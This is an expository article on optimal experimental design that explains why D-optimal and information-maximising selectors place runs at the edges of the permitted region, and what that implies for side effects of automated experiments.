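# Why information-optimal experiments favour extreme interventions, and what that means for side effects

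## How an experiment is chosen by the information it will give

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with deciding what data to collect. An experimenter can usually choose some details, such as the dose to give, the load to apply, when to draw blood or where to put a sensor. Some choices would reveal a lot about the system under study and others almost nothing, and anyone with a mathematical model of the system can estimate beforehand which are which. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the field back to agricultural trials in the early twentieth century and date many of its core ideas to around the middle of that century. One of these was the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 proposal to score an experiment by the information it is expected to give. Computers at the time could rarely do the calculation, but today's often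 can, and software now chooses experiments this way, sometimes in a loop with very little human attention.

The most informative experiment can be a drastic one. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist with two explanations of how a drug slows down an enzyme. Either the drug competes with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it attaches elsewhere on the enzyme. Both explanations may fit the first measurements equally well, but adding a large amount of the molecule distinguishes them, because they then predict different reaction rates. Such a large amount is rarely a problem in a test tube but may well be one in a patient, and the calculation used to choose the experiment is the same in both cases.

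### The parts of a selector

An experiment selector is a procedure that scores possible experiments and picks one. It needs a model, a permitted region, a criterion and an optimiser.

The model is a formula with unknown parameters. Given a setting and some values for the parameters, it yields a probability for every possible outcome. About the simplest useful model is a straight line with noise, outcome = intercept + slope × setting + noise, or in symbols

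$$y = a + bx + \varepsilon .$$

The experimenter chooses the setting $x$ and measures the outcome $y$. Choosing $x$ is an intervention because the experimenter sets its value instead of waiting to observe one. The intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ are unknown, and $\varepsilon$ is a normally distributed random error with variance $\sigma^2$.

The permitted region is the set of settings the selector may choose from. For this straight line, it is every $x$ from −1 to 1. The units are arbitrary, so −1 could be the lowest dose a trial allows and 1 the highest. A setting on the boundary of the region, here −1 or 1, is an extreme setting. People choose the region, often for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the limits of the equipment or what a regulator will accept.

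Most experiments have more than one run, so the experimenter usually chooses a design, which is a list of settings with the share of runs, or weight, that each one gets. Each setting is called a design point. *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, a paper on dose-response experiments, gives the example of a dose level with a weight of 0.25, which gets 25 out of 100 observations. A design is usually written as $\xi$, and this notation also covers a single run at a single setting.

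The criterion scores each candidate design, and the optimiser searches the permitted region for the design with the best score. The system that Yuh and colleagues built has all four parts. A language model proposes equations that might describe the system under study, and a numerical program fits their parameters and weights each equation by how well it accounts for the data. The experiment must come from a set of allowed conditions. The criterion is how much information the next measurement is expected to give about which equation is right and about each equation's parameters. The optimiser climbs from five random starting points and keeps the best result. On four simulated benchmarks, the system ended with lower prediction error than every method they compared it with. Because the experiments were simulated, an extreme choice could not damage anything.

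### The information matrix and D-optimality

The older family of criteria starts from the errors in the estimates. Suppose an experimenter makes $n$ runs of the straight-line experiment at settings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and fits the line by least squares. The information matrix records how precisely these runs pin down each parameter:

$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} n & \sum x_i \\ \sum x_i & \sum x_i^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

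This is the two-parameter case of a general formula from Huan and colleagues, in which each run adds a matrix to the total. The diagonal entries of the inverse of $F$ are the variances of the two estimates, and the off-diagonal entries are their covariance, so a "large" $F$ means small errors.

Two matrices have no natural order, though, so the experimenter must boil $F$ down to one number, and the number chosen expresses a goal. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the estimates. E-optimality minimises the variance in the worst-determined direction. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $F$, which for the straight line is

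$$\det F = \frac{n\sum x_i^2 - \left(\sum x_i\right)^2}{\sigma^4}.$$

The pairs of intercept and slope compatible with the data form an ellipse, and a larger determinant means an ellipse of smaller area. One advantage of this criterion is that the D-optimal design stays the same when the parameters' units change, for example from grams to milligrams. This is not generally true of the other criteria.

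With four runs, two at −0.5 and two at 0.5, and a noise variance of 1, the determinant is 4, the variance of the intercept is 0.25 and the variance of the slope is 1. If all four runs are at 0.5 instead, the determinant drops to zero, because the data determine the line's height only at that point and a line of any slope will fit. With two runs at 0 and two at 1, the determinant is 4 again, but the variance of the intercept is 0.5, twice that of the first design. The first design is therefore better than the third under A-optimality, while the two are equal under D-optimality.

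For the straight line, $F$ depends only on the settings. In most other models it also depends on the true values of the parameters, which the experiment is meant to find. A common way to handle this is to use a best guess for those values. *Specimen design for material parameter identification using topology optimization* (2026) does this for the shape of a test specimen. Its method is to compute the best shape near the current estimate, run the test, update the estimate, and compute the next shape. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) object in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that a point estimate can lead to poor choices because it leaves out the experimenter's uncertainty about the unknown. They prefer a criterion that averages over this uncertainty from the start.

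### Entropy and expected information gain

That criterion is Lindley's. It requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ that expresses what the experimenter believes before the run. After an outcome $y$, Bayes' rule turns the prior $p(\theta)$ into a posterior $p(\theta \mid y, \xi)$. The measure of uncertainty in either of them is the entropy,

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\int p(\theta)\log p(\theta)\, d\theta ,$$

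with a sum in place of the integral if $\theta$ can take only separate values. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin certain to land heads has none. For a normal distribution, halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by exactly one bit, whatever the width at the start.

The information gain from an outcome is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. It can be negative, since a surprising outcome may leave the experimenter less sure than before. Because the outcome isn't known in advance, the selector averages the gain over all the outcomes the model predicts, weighting each by its predicted probability. This average, the expected information gain, is never negative, and it is zero only if the outcome is statistically independent of the parameters. Statisticians also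 call it "Lindley's measure", as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) do in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*.

Written out, with the average taken over parameters from the prior and outcomes from the model, the expected information gain of a design is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)}\right].$$

Bayes' rule says that the posterior equals $p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\,p(\theta)/p(y \mid \xi)$, where $p(y \mid \xi)$ is the overall prediction for the outcome, averaged over the prior. Substituting this cancels the prior and leaves

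$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y, \theta \mid \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)\,p(\theta)}\right].$$

The last expression is the definition of the mutual information between the parameters and the outcome, which measures how far the two are from being independent. Mutual information is symmetric, and as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes, the two directions have different interpretations. In one direction it is the drop in uncertainty about the parameters on learning the outcome. In the other it is the drop in uncertainty about the outcome on learning the parameters:

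$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(y \mid \xi) - H(y \mid \theta, \xi).$$

The second version is often easier to reason with. A good experiment has an outcome that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the parameters were known. An experiment whose outcome is pure noise scores zero, because knowing the parameters would not help to predict it. If the noise is equally strong at every setting, the last term is constant, so the selector picks the setting where the model's prediction is most uncertain.

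For a straight-line model, the expected information gain is the same whether it is calculated from the outcome or from the parameters. Suppose the intercept and slope have independent normal priors with variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the experiment is a single run at $x = 0.5$. The predicted variance of the outcome is then 2.25, with 1 from the intercept, 0.25 from the slope and 1 from the noise. If the parameters were known, only the noise variance would remain, so the outcome's entropy would be lower by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2.25/1)$, or about 0.58 bits. The run also reduces the determinant of the parameters' covariance matrix from 1 to 1/2.25, and half the logarithm of that ratio is again 0.58 bits.

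Huan and colleagues show that, with a linear model and normal distributions, maximising expected information gain amounts to D-optimality with the prior's information added to the matrix. The prior can therefore break ties between designs that are otherwise equal under D-optimality. With the priors above, the design with runs at 0 and 1 gives slightly more expected information than the one with runs at −0.5 and 0.5 (1.73 bits against 1.66).

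Few realistic models allow such a simple calculation. The usual substitute is to draw parameters from the prior, simulate an outcome, and compare its probability under those parameters with its average probability under many other draws. In *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a finite list of possible experiments. Their algorithm starts with rough estimates, drops the candidates that are probably worse, and uses more computation to refine the estimates for the rest until one is left. In most of their settings the estimates were too high, and the error was larger for more informative experiments. They consider this helpful because it widens the gap between candidates, but it also means that the chosen experiment's score may overstate how informative it is.

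### Where selectors are in use

Self-driving laboratories combine robotic equipment with an algorithm that uses the results so far to pick the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists active learning and Bayesian optimisation among the common ways of picking. Information is seldom the only aim in these laboratories. *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026) describes a search for conditions that promise the most information "toward some goal". In clinical research, *Optimizing Clinical Study Designs for CAR‐T Cell Therapy* uses D-optimality to find the time windows for sampling patients. In engineering, *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Constitutive Model Calibration* (2023) uses expected information gain to choose, at each step, the direction in which to strain a cross-shaped specimen, though so far with simulated data. *Superintelligent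 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be more likely to generate an experiment the greater its information gain, with a separate guardrail against dangerous experiments.

### What enters the score

The design $\xi$ enters the formula for expected information gain only as a condition on the predicted outcome $y$, and the same is true of the information matrix. Rainforth and colleagues put the general principle in terms of the expected utility "of the acquired data", and they count any auxiliary recordings as part of that data. So if a trial records nausea and the model covers it, nausea can raise the score of a dose by revealing something about the parameters, but its unpleasantness cannot lower the score. Unrecorded nausea has no effect on the score.

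A side effect here means any consequence of running an experiment other than the data it produces. Two experiments with the same predicted data get the same score, however much their side effects differ. With the priors above, a single run at −0.5 and a single run at 0.5 each score 0.58 bits. If the scale runs from cooling to heating, and heating cracks the vessel after the measurement, both runs still score 0.58 bits.

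The general decision-theoretic framework that Huan and colleagues describe lets the value of an experiment depend on the design itself as well as on the outcome and the parameters, so it can include a penalty on the design. Plain information gain includes no such penalty. Unless someone adds one, any limits on what an experiment may do to the world have to come from the permitted region.

A planned heart-failure trial in children shows how this works when people set the permitted region carefully. Lava, Di Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Empagliflozin in paediatric heart failure*, used a D-optimality routine to decide when to take blood samples after the first dose. Recruitment limited the trial to twelve patients, the rules on blood volume allowed six samples for this purpose on the first day, and the children could stay for at most eight hours. These limits came from outside the criterion.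 The best single schedule within them put the samples at 1.0, 2.2, 2.5, 4.4, 7.7 and 8.0 hours. Four of the six times are well inside the permitted range, but the last is exactly at the limit. In another version, with four groups of patients and a stay of six hours, the final sample in every group was at six hours. Lava and colleagues also simulated a much denser schedule for comparison, with 13 samples per child, but ruled it out as ethically unacceptable, a judgement that cannot be derived from the determinant of an information matrix.

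The eight-hour limit worked because the people who set it knew what it was for. A limit is less dependable when a selector runs by itself over settings whose consequences nobody has fully listed. If the most informative design lies on the boundary of the permitted region, as it provably does for the straight line, whoever set the boundary has in effect chosen how severe the experiment will be, perhaps without meaning to. Anyone judging such a selector therefore has to ask how far the criterion will push the setting, and how that will affect everything the data don't record.

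## Finding where the best design lies in a linear model

For a straight line, a selector that follows D-optimality puts every run at one end of the permitted region or the other. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Similar reasoning covers curves and experiments with several factors, which are the variables the experimenter sets.

All of these are linear models in the statistician's sense. The predicted outcome is a sum of known functions of the setting, each multiplied by an unknown parameter, so even the curve $a + bx + cx^2$ counts as linear. The best design for such a model doesn't depend on the true values of the parameters, and anyone can work it out before the first run. (Models that are nonlinear in their parameters are different, and their most informative setting can lie well inside the region.)

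### Why the slope pulls runs to the ends

Least squares estimates the slope of the line as

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar x)\, y_i}{S}, \qquad S = \sum (x_i - \bar x)^2 ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean setting. The estimate is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weight on $y_i$ is $(x_i - \bar x)/S$. The errors in different runs are independent, so the variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is $S/S^2$, which leaves

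$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

The noise variance is divided by the sum of squared distances from the mean setting. A measurement error of a given size tilts the fitted line less when the runs are far apart. For ten runs the differences are large:

| Ten runs | Sum of squared distances | Variance of the slope | Runs needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
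| Five at each end | 10 | $0.10\,\sigma^2$ | 10 |
| Evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | 4.07 | $0.25\,\sigma^2$ | 28 |
| Five at each of ±0.5 | 2.5 | $0.40\,\sigma^2$ | 40 |

No design has a larger sum $S$ than the one in the first row. The sum equals $\sum x_i^2 - n\bar x^2$, and no $x_i^2$ can exceed 1, so $S$ is at most $n$. It reaches $n$ only if half the runs are at −1 and half are at 1. The determinant of the information matrix for the line is $nS/\sigma^4$, so this design is also the D-optimal one.

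In 1918, the Danish statistician Kirstine Smith already treated this result as obvious in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*. For a linear function, she would split the observations into two equal groups and place them "as far apart from each other as feasible", provided the measurements were equally accurate everywhere. If the error grows towards the ends, the best place for the two groups may be further in.

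The pull towards extreme settings comes from estimating the slope, not the intercept. Gustav Elfving's geometric method illustrates this. Elfving (1952), in *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory*, showed that the best way to estimate any single quantity in a two-parameter model needs at most two kinds of observation. *Gustav Elfving*, by Draper, Mäkeläinen and colleagues, describes how to find them. Each available setting $x$ becomes a point $(1, x)$, whose coordinates are the multipliers of the intercept and the slope, and has a mirror image at $(-1, -x)$. For settings from −1 to 1, these points form two vertical segments, and a string pulled tight around them forms a square. A ray then runs from the centre in the direction of the quantity of interest.

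The ray for the slope goes straight up and leaves the square halfway along the top edge. The corners of that edge stand for the settings 1 and −1, so each gets half the runs. The ray for the intercept goes sideways and leaves the square at the point for the setting 0, so an experimenter could put every run there. Any other design whose settings average zero would do equally well. Sagnol (2014) leaves the proof as an exercise in *Lecture #5 Notes*. An experimenter who only wants to know the outcome at the usual dose therefore has no statistical reason to go near the limits.

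### Widening the permitted region

Suppose the region runs from $-L$ to $L$ instead of from −1 to 1. The best design still has half the runs at each end, and the variance of the slope becomes $\sigma^2/(nL^2)$. Doubling the limits reduces the variance as much as quadrupling the number of runs.

Hoel (1958), in *Efficiency Problems in Polynomial Estimation*, compared two ways of doubling the number of evenly spaced observations, either within the same interval or over one twice as long. For a straight line, going from ten observations to twenty reduces the variance of the slope from $0.25\,\sigma^2$ to $0.14\,\sigma^2$ in the same interval and to $0.03\,\sigma^2$ in the longer one.

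A first-order model contains only an intercept and a slope for each factor. In such a model, widening any factor's range always yields more information, however wide the range already is. Anyone judging a selector can test for this by enlarging the permitted region in the software, without running any experiments, and seeing where the chosen settings go. If they move out with the limit every time, the limit determines how severe the experiment will be, and somebody should be able to explain why it was set there.

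### Checking a design with the equivalence theorem

The algebra above works for one line. For other linear models, the standard tool is a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) proved in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*.

Some notation is needed first. Let $f(x)$ be the list of known functions in the model and $p$ the number of parameters. For the straight line, $f(x) = (1, x)$ and $p = 2$. If a design $\xi$ gives the share $w_i$ of the runs to setting $x_i$, the information per run, leaving out the noise variance, is

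$$M(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\, f(x_i) f(x_i)^{\mathsf T}.$$

After $n$ runs, the fitted model's prediction of the mean outcome at a setting $x$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$ times

$$d(x, \xi) = f(x)^{\mathsf T} M(\xi)^{-1} f(x).$$

This $d$ is the variance function. It shows where in the region the predictions will be good and where they will be poor. According to the theorem, these three statements about a design are equivalent:

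1. The design is D-optimal.
2. The design makes the largest value of $d$ over the permitted region as small as possible.
3. The largest value of $d$ over the permitted region is exactly $p$.

Part of the proof uses the fact that, for any design, the average of $d$ over the design's own runs is $p$. The maximum of $d$ therefore can't be below $p$. When the maximum is exactly $p$, every design point must have $d = p$, because an average can equal the maximum only if all the values do. So the prediction variance of a D-optimal design is largest at its design points.

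This looks odd, since those are the only settings with data. To see why it happens, suppose the experimenter moves a small share of the design's runs to another setting $x$. The logarithm of the determinant then changes at the rate $d(x, \xi) - p$. If $d$ were above $p$ anywhere, moving runs there would improve the design, so at the optimum $d$ is at most $p$ everywhere. The logarithm of the determinant is also a concave function of the design, so a design that no small move can improve is the best one overall.

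Here is the theorem at work on the straight line, starting from a poor guess.

1. Write down $f(x) = (1, x)$ and count the parameters, so $p = 2$.
2. Propose a design, say half the runs at −0.5 and half at 0.5.
3. Compute the variance function. The matrix $M$ has 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $d(x) = 1 + 4x^2$.
4. Look for the maximum over the whole region. At ±0.5 the function equals 2, but at ±1 it equals 5. The design fails, and the place where it fails is where the runs should go.
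5. Try half the runs at each end. Now $d(x) = 1 + x^2$, whose maximum is 2, at the ends. This equals $p$, so no design has a larger determinant.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommended much the same procedure: guess a family of designs, maximise the determinant within it, then use the third statement to check the best one against every other design. A reviewer can do this check without trusting the optimiser, because a plot of $d$ over the region will show whether the selector's list of settings and shares is optimal.

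In a first-order model, the same reasoning shows that the D-optimal design points for a box-shaped region are all corners. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a constant or a single factor, so $d$ is a quadratic function that curves upwards in every direction. Along any straight segment, such a function is largest at one of the two ends. Its peaks over the box are therefore all corners, and D-optimal design points have to be at peaks of $d$.

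Many automatic selectors add one run at a time instead of planning a whole design. A new run at $x$ multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by one plus the ratio of the current prediction variance at $x$ to the noise variance. The best next run is therefore where the prediction is least certain, which in a first-order model is again a corner, whatever the earlier runs were.

The theorem treats the shares as continuous numbers, a simplification that Draper and colleagues trace to Elfving's 1952 paper, but real runs come in whole numbers. With eleven runs on a straight line, one end has to get six, which makes the variance of the slope less than 1% larger than the ideal. In some models, rounding also slightly changes where the design points lie. *Removal of Redundant Candidate Points for the Exact D-Optimal Design Problem* (2025) reports that the vectors $f(x)$ of D-optimal design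 points lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the candidates. If the number of runs is fixed, an optimal design may also use candidates from inside the ellipsoid.

### Curved responses add points inside but keep the ends

Two settings can't reveal a curve. To estimate the quadratic model $a + bx + cx^2$ the experimenter needs at least three, and symmetry suggests −1, 0 and 1. Let $q$ be the total share of runs at the two ends. The determinant of $M$ is then $q^2(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 2/3$, so each of the three settings gets one third of the runs. This is only the best design in the family. Inverting $M$ gives the variance function

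$$d(x) = 3 - 4.5x^2 + 4.5x^4 ,$$

which equals 3 at −1, 0 and 1 and is lower everywhere between them, with a minimum of about 1.9 near ±0.71. The model has three parameters, the maximum is 3, and so the design is D-optimal among all designs on the region.

The cubic model has four parameters, and its D-optimal design has a quarter of the runs at each of ±1 and ±1/√5, or about ±0.45. Its variance function is

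$$d(x) = 4 - 18.75\left(x^2 - \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2\left(1 - x^2\right).$$

The term after the minus sign is never negative inside the region and is zero at exactly those four settings, so the maximum is 4, as the theorem requires.

Smith had found both designs by 1918. Lohr's *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer* describes the research as part of her doctoral dissertation. She was trying to make the largest prediction error as small as possible, not to maximise a determinant, and she worked through the polynomials up to the sixth degree by hand. Each design takes the same number of observations at each of the settings listed.

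| Degree of polynomial | Design points | Share of runs at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 100% |
| 2 | ±1, 0 | 67% |
| 3 | ±1, ±0.45 | 50% |
| 4 | ±1, ±0.65, 0 | 40% |
| 5 | ±1, ±0.77, ±0.29 | 33% |
| 6 | ±1, ±0.83, ±0.47, 0 | 29% |

*The Spacing of Observations in Polynomial Regression* (Guest, 1958) later gave general formulas for the designs that minimise the largest prediction variance. In the same year, Hoel derived the designs that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. The equivalence theorem implies that these are the same designs.

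Optimal designs for higher-degree polynomials put a smaller share of runs at the ends of the region, but always put some there. Smith explains that a polynomial fitted to exactly as many groups of runs as it has parameters passes through the mean of each group. Beyond the outermost group, the fitted curve multiplies that group's mean by more than one, so the prediction variance is higher there than at the group itself. If the outermost group were inside the region, the variance function would exceed $p$ between that group and the boundary, and the design could not be optimal. Widening the region moves the whole design outwards. For the quadratic, doubling the limits reduces the variance of the curvature coefficient $c$ by a factor of 16.

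The designs in the table have as few settings as their models allow. de la Garza (1954), in *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression*, showed why more are unnecessary. Take any design for a polynomial of degree $m$, however many settings it has. Some design with only $m+1$ settings has exactly the same information matrix, and it stays within the range of the original. Ten evenly spaced runs on a straight line, for example, are worth the same as five runs at each of ±0.64. (Matching a design exactly may require shares that aren't whole numbers of runs. Escobar (1983), in *Spacing Of Information In Polynomial Regression*, proved the result in this form and cleared up a disagreement between de la Garza and Kiefer about it.)

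De la Garza had chemical plants in mind. The setting was the operating pressure, which could take any value the equipment tolerated. After every change of pressure, operators had to wait for the process to settle and perhaps lost production, so using few settings saved time and possibly output. As Smith warned, this depends on knowing the degree of the polynomial beforehand, because data from the minimum number of settings can't show that the curve has the wrong form.

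### Several factors at once

With $K$ factors, each ranging from −1 to 1, the permitted region is a box with $2^K$ corners, where every factor is at one of its limits. Harman, Filová and Rosa (2023), in *The Polytope of Optimal Approximate Designs*, work through the case of three factors and a first-order model. Dividing the observations equally among the eight corners is D-optimal. The variance function for this design is $1 + x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, which reaches its maximum only at the corners. That maximum is 4, equal to the number of parameters in the model, as D-optimality requires.

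Suppose someone has checked the safety of the three factors one at a time, raising each to its upper limit while keeping the other two low. Those tests covered the corner with everything low and the three corners with one factor high. They missed the three corners with two factors high and the one with all three high, where the equal-shares design puts half its runs. A vessel may withstand its highest temperature at low pressure, and its highest pressure at low temperature, but not both together. If the tests instead kept the other factors at their middle values, they covered no corners at all. With $K$ factors, each corner is then $\sqrt{K}$ times as far from the centre as any tested setting, or more than three times as far for ten factors.

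Experimenters have some room to avoid the worst corner. Harman and colleagues show that the eight-corner design is one of infinitely many optimal designs. Another puts a quarter of the runs at the all-low corner and a quarter at each of the three corners with exactly two factors high. It never sets all three factors high, and it loses no information. A third puts a quarter at the all-high corner and a quarter at each corner with exactly one factor high. All the other optimal designs are mixtures of these two four-corner designs, so every optimal design includes at least one combination that the one-at-a-time tests missed.

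Freise, Holling and Schwabe (2018), in *Optimal designs for two-level main effects models on a restricted design region*, studied how much worse the best design becomes when the number of factors that may be high at once is capped. They applied this to test questions built from rules, where too many rules make a question too hard and the linear model doubtful. If there is no lower limit on the number of high factors, the best design under the cap is as good as the best without it, provided the cap is at least $(K+1)/2$, where $K$ is the number of factors. The cap can therefore be as low as two for three factors and six for ten. With only two factors, excluding the all-high corner makes the best design worse.

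A tighter cap means more runs are needed for the same precision. If only one factor may be high at a time, the D-optimal design divides the runs equally among the all-low corner and the corners with a single factor high, which are exactly the combinations that the one-at-a-time safety tests covered. With three factors, each slope then has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$, against $\sigma^2/n$ for the best unrestricted design, so the experimenter needs twice as many runs. With ten factors, the experimenter needs 5.5 times as many. Doing these extra runs to stay within the tested combinations seems very reasonable if runs are inexpensive and the possible harms are serious.

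The freedom to leave out the all-high corner depends on the assumption that the factors don't change one another's effects. *Optimal designs for K-factor two-level models with first-order interactions* (2018) adds a term for each pair of factors, and dividing the runs equally among all the corners remains optimal. With three factors, this is the only optimal design, because all D-optimal designs for a model have the same information matrix, by the theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, and here only equal division produces it. The best design restricted to the other seven corners is about 85% as efficient, so it needs about 18% more runs for the same precision. Someone who wants to know whether two factors aggravate each other has a reason to raise them together, and a selector with interaction terms in its model will do so.

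### How much the criterion matters

All the usual criteria give the same design for a straight line, but for curves they lead to designs with different numbers of runs at the ends. A-, D- and E-optimality concern errors in the parameter estimates, while G- and I-optimality concern the variance of predictions. G-optimality minimises the largest prediction variance in the region (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026), which by the equivalence theorem gives the D-optimal design. I-optimality minimises the average prediction variance over the region, and *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) credits it to Studden in 1977.

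For the quadratic model with 60 runs, the optimal designs all use the settings −1, 0 and 1, but in different proportions. The table gives variances in units of $\sigma^2/n$.

| Criterion | Runs at the two ends | Runs in the middle | Worst prediction variance | Average prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and G | 40 | 20 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| A and I | 30 | 30 | 4.00 | 2.13 |
| E | 24 | 36 | 5.00 | 2.22 |

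I-optimality puts more runs inside the region because it averages prediction variance over the region. Most of the region is inside, so somewhat worse predictions at the ends add little to the average. The difference is bigger for the cubic, where I-optimality puts about 31% of the runs at the ends and D-optimality puts 50% there.

The choice of criterion should depend on what the experimenter wants to know. *The Statistical Compass* contrasts a dose-response study that needs the whole curve, because the label will list several doses, with one that needs only the dose at which the response crosses a threshold. The first calls for something like D- or G-optimality, and the second for a criterion aimed at that one dose. Even a narrow question can require runs at the ends of the range. For estimating the coefficient of $x^3$ in a cubic on the range from −1 to 1, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, in *Optimum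 Designs in Regression Problems*, found that the best design has one sixth of the runs at each end and one third at each of ±0.5. A design with equal numbers of runs at evenly spaced settings would require over 38% more observations to estimate the coefficient as precisely.

D-optimality is a popular default, but concentrating observations at the ends of the range doesn't always give better estimates. *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models* (2025) uses simulation to compare three criteria in a generalised linear model, a family that includes models for yes-or-no outcomes and for counts. The D-optimal design gave the least accurate coefficient estimates at every sample size. By the A-criterion, it was 57% as efficient as the A-optimal design. The I-optimal design was 81% as efficient, and its estimates were nearly as accurate as the best.

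Changing the criterion can therefore reduce the number of extreme runs with little loss of information. In the quadratic example, switching from D- to I-optimality removes ten of the forty runs at the ends and improves the average prediction. The other thirty are still at −1 and 1, as severe as before. If a single run at the limit could do serious damage, only a smaller permitted region or a penalty on extreme settings will help.

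## How expected information gain grows with the size of an intervention

In a first-order model, a wider permitted region always yields more information. The determinant of an information matrix is hard to weigh against anything else, but expected information gain is measured in bits, so a reviewer can use it to compare one severe run with one mild run or a hundred mild ones. For a straight-line model, the gain grows without limit as the intervention gets larger, but more and more slowly. With a flexible model, however, a selector may choose an extreme setting for almost no extra information.

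### The gain from one run

The simplest case is an outcome proportional to the setting,

$$y = bx + \varepsilon ,$$

where only the slope $b$ is unknown. Suppose the prior for the slope is normal with variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ at every setting.

The predicted variance of the outcome is $x^2\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, and it would be $\sigma^2$ if the slope were known. A normal distribution has an entropy of $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e \times \text{variance})$, so the difference between the two entropies is

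$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{x^2\tau^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{x^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, give the general formula for linear models with normal distributions and interpret it as a signal-to-noise ratio. In the one-slope case, the signal is the spread in outcomes that comes from the unknown slope. It grows with the square of the setting, while the noise stays the same. (For nonlinear models they derive upper and lower bounds of a similar form, which are looser the more nonlinear the model is.)

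With both variances equal to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Setting | Expected gain (bits) | Standard deviation of the slope afterwards | Runs at setting 1 that give the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0010 | 1,000,000 |

Once the signal is well above the noise, each doubling of the setting adds about one bit to the expected information gain, and each tenfold increase adds about 3.3 bits. The gain grows much faster in proportion when the setting is very small. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the gain, from 0.007 to 0.028 bits.

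Each extra unit of size therefore adds less and less information. The gain is about 0.72 bits per unit around a setting of 1, 0.14 around 10, and 0.014 around 100. A selector that maximises only total information will still choose the largest setting allowed, because the total keeps rising with size, but even a modest penalty on size could make it choose a much smaller one.

The gain can grow without limit because a slope can always be known more precisely. The answer to a yes-or-no question, however, can provide at most one bit. Suppose the slope is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the noise variance is again 1. A run at a setting of 1 then gives about 0.16 bits, a run at 2 gives 0.49, a run at 4 gives 0.91, and a run at 10 gives very nearly the full bit, so going from 10 to 100 would add almost nothing. When a selector keeps choosing larger interventions, it's worth checking whether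 anyone needs the exact size of the effect or only needs to know whether there is one.

Requiring a minimum amount of information per run can push experimenters toward larger interventions. Suppose a laboratory tries to avoid wasting runs by approving only those expected to yield at least one bit about the slope. With both variances at 1, the first run needs a setting of about 1.7. That run cuts the variance of the slope to a quarter, so the second run needs a setting of about 3.5 to yield another expected bit. The third needs 6.9, and the tenth needs almost 900. In this model, the rule forces the experimenter to double the intervention with each run.

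### Trading size for repetition

If the experimenter makes $n$ runs at the same setting, the gain becomes

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x, n) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{n x^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Expected information gain depends on the intervention size $x$ and the number of runs $n$ only through the product $nx^2$. One run at size 10 and 100 runs at size 1 both give 3.33 bits and leave the same uncertainty about the slope. An experimenter can therefore always make the intervention $k$ times smaller and gain the same information by doing $k^2$ times as many runs, whatever the prior variance and the noise variance are.

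Whether the mild version is better depends on how harm grows with the setting. In a drug trial, the mild version gives one unit each to 100 people instead of ten units to one person. If the harm to each person is proportional to the dose, the mild version does ten times as much harm in total, and if it is proportional to the square of the dose, the two versions do equal harm. The mild version is better if harm grows faster than that, or if it begins only above some threshold, as with a vessel that withstands a pressure of 1 a hundred times but may well burst at 10.

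The exchange rate also assumes that errors in different runs are independent. Repetition can't average out an error that all the runs share, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.1, on top of the usual noise variance of 1. A hundred runs at 1 then give 1.67 bits about the slope, and even an unlimited number would give only 1.73. A single run at 10 gives 3.26 bits, because the shared error is small compared with the larger effect. Anyone proposing to replace a severe run with many mild ones should first find out how large the shared error is.

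### Choosing the variable and the value in causal experiments

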